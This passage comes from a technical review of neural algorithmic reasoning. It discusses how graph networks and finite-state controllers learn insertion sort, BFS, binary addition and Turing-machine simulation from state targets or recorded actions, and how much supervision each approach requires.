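When Mylonas and Spyropoulos removed the virtual node's own target and kept all the others, the network sorted 0% of the lists, even at length 16. They had expected the targets for states and values to be sufficient. The virtual node had access to all the information it needed, and the state targets indirectly rewarded the right summary, because next_j could not change at the right time without it.

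Because the score is all or nothing, the failure may look more complete than it is. One missed change from next_j to j can stop the sort, so a network could predict nearly every state correctly and still sort no lists. In a random list of 16, an insertion ends only about once in every five steps, and only a few of the 16 positions change state as a result, so getting these changes wrong may add little to the average loss. The loss can therefore be a poor guide to whether the algorithm works, as in the flood experiments, where rare deep nodes contributed almost nothing to the BFS loss.

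By this point, the designer has supplied most of insertion sort. The chain determines which elements can interact, the comparison bits replace the numerical work, and the six states are the program's variables. The targets specify every state and value at every step, and when each insertion ends. The network only has to learn a table of transitions that a programmer could write in a few lines. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge this trade-off and present insertion sort as a controlled setting rather than as a new way to sort.

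Rodionov and Prokhorenkova supply less supervision, with no targets for which neighbour a node should attend to or which operations it should perform on the numbers. The same processor design works for six algorithms. But their hints still determine the list of states, which the hint-free BFS networks failed to find.

### Learning the states from actions

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train a small controller to reproduce the steps of an expert program without seeing the program's internal state. The controller moves over a grid of symbols, reading and writing one cell at a time, and its training data record what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved. In insertion sort, this would be like showing the swaps without the labels i, j and k.

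The controller is not a graph network. Its hidden state is a vector h, and the symbol x that it reads selects three matrices:

- new h = A[x] h
- scores for what to write = B[x] h
- scores for where to move = C[x] h

If h contains a single 1 and each column of A[x] does too, this is an ordinary finite-state machine. Papazov and colleagues let h vary continuously during training and extract a discrete machine afterwards. In one version, each column of A[x] is a set of probabilities, and they keep only the most likely transition in each.

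The controller learned to add binary numbers of 5,000 digits, the largest size tested, from 25 recorded runs of addition with at most three digits. Another controller learned to simulate Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers, from 75 runs of five programs. It also ran five programs that were not in its training data. Papazov and colleagues proved that the extracted machines are equivalent to the expert programs on inputs of any length. The proofs for the trained networks themselves need extra assumptions about numerical stability, which the researchers checked only by experiment.

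These controllers learned their own states, unlike the hint-free BFS networks, but they were trained with a target at every step. They also read only one cell at a time, so they can't take the kind of shortcut that a fully connected graph network can.

Papazov and colleagues justify the recorded actions with Gold's 1967 theorem that no learning method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, however many it receives. Records of actions avoid this limit. But the theorem concerns the whole class of computable functions, so it doesn't rule out a suitably designed network learning a particular algorithm from answers alone, as Nerem and colleagues showed for Bellman-Ford.

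*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* gives the learner more information than hints do. It trains networks on the individual instructions that a node follows, written in bits, and never on whole runs, so somebody must first break the algorithm down into those instructions. A graph network then applies the average of the trained networks' predictions at every node and rounds the result to 0 or 1 before sending any message. The paper proves that, with infinitely wide networks and a limit on each node's number of neighbours, training leads with high probability to exact execution of BFS, DFS and Bellman-Ford.

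*Weights to Code* (2026) trains a transformer while lowering the temperature until the network is fully discrete, then works out what each part does and reconstructs a readable program. For discrete graph networks, Yandex Research leaves training without hints to future work, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos leave open whether a network could discover the necessary states and global signals by itself.
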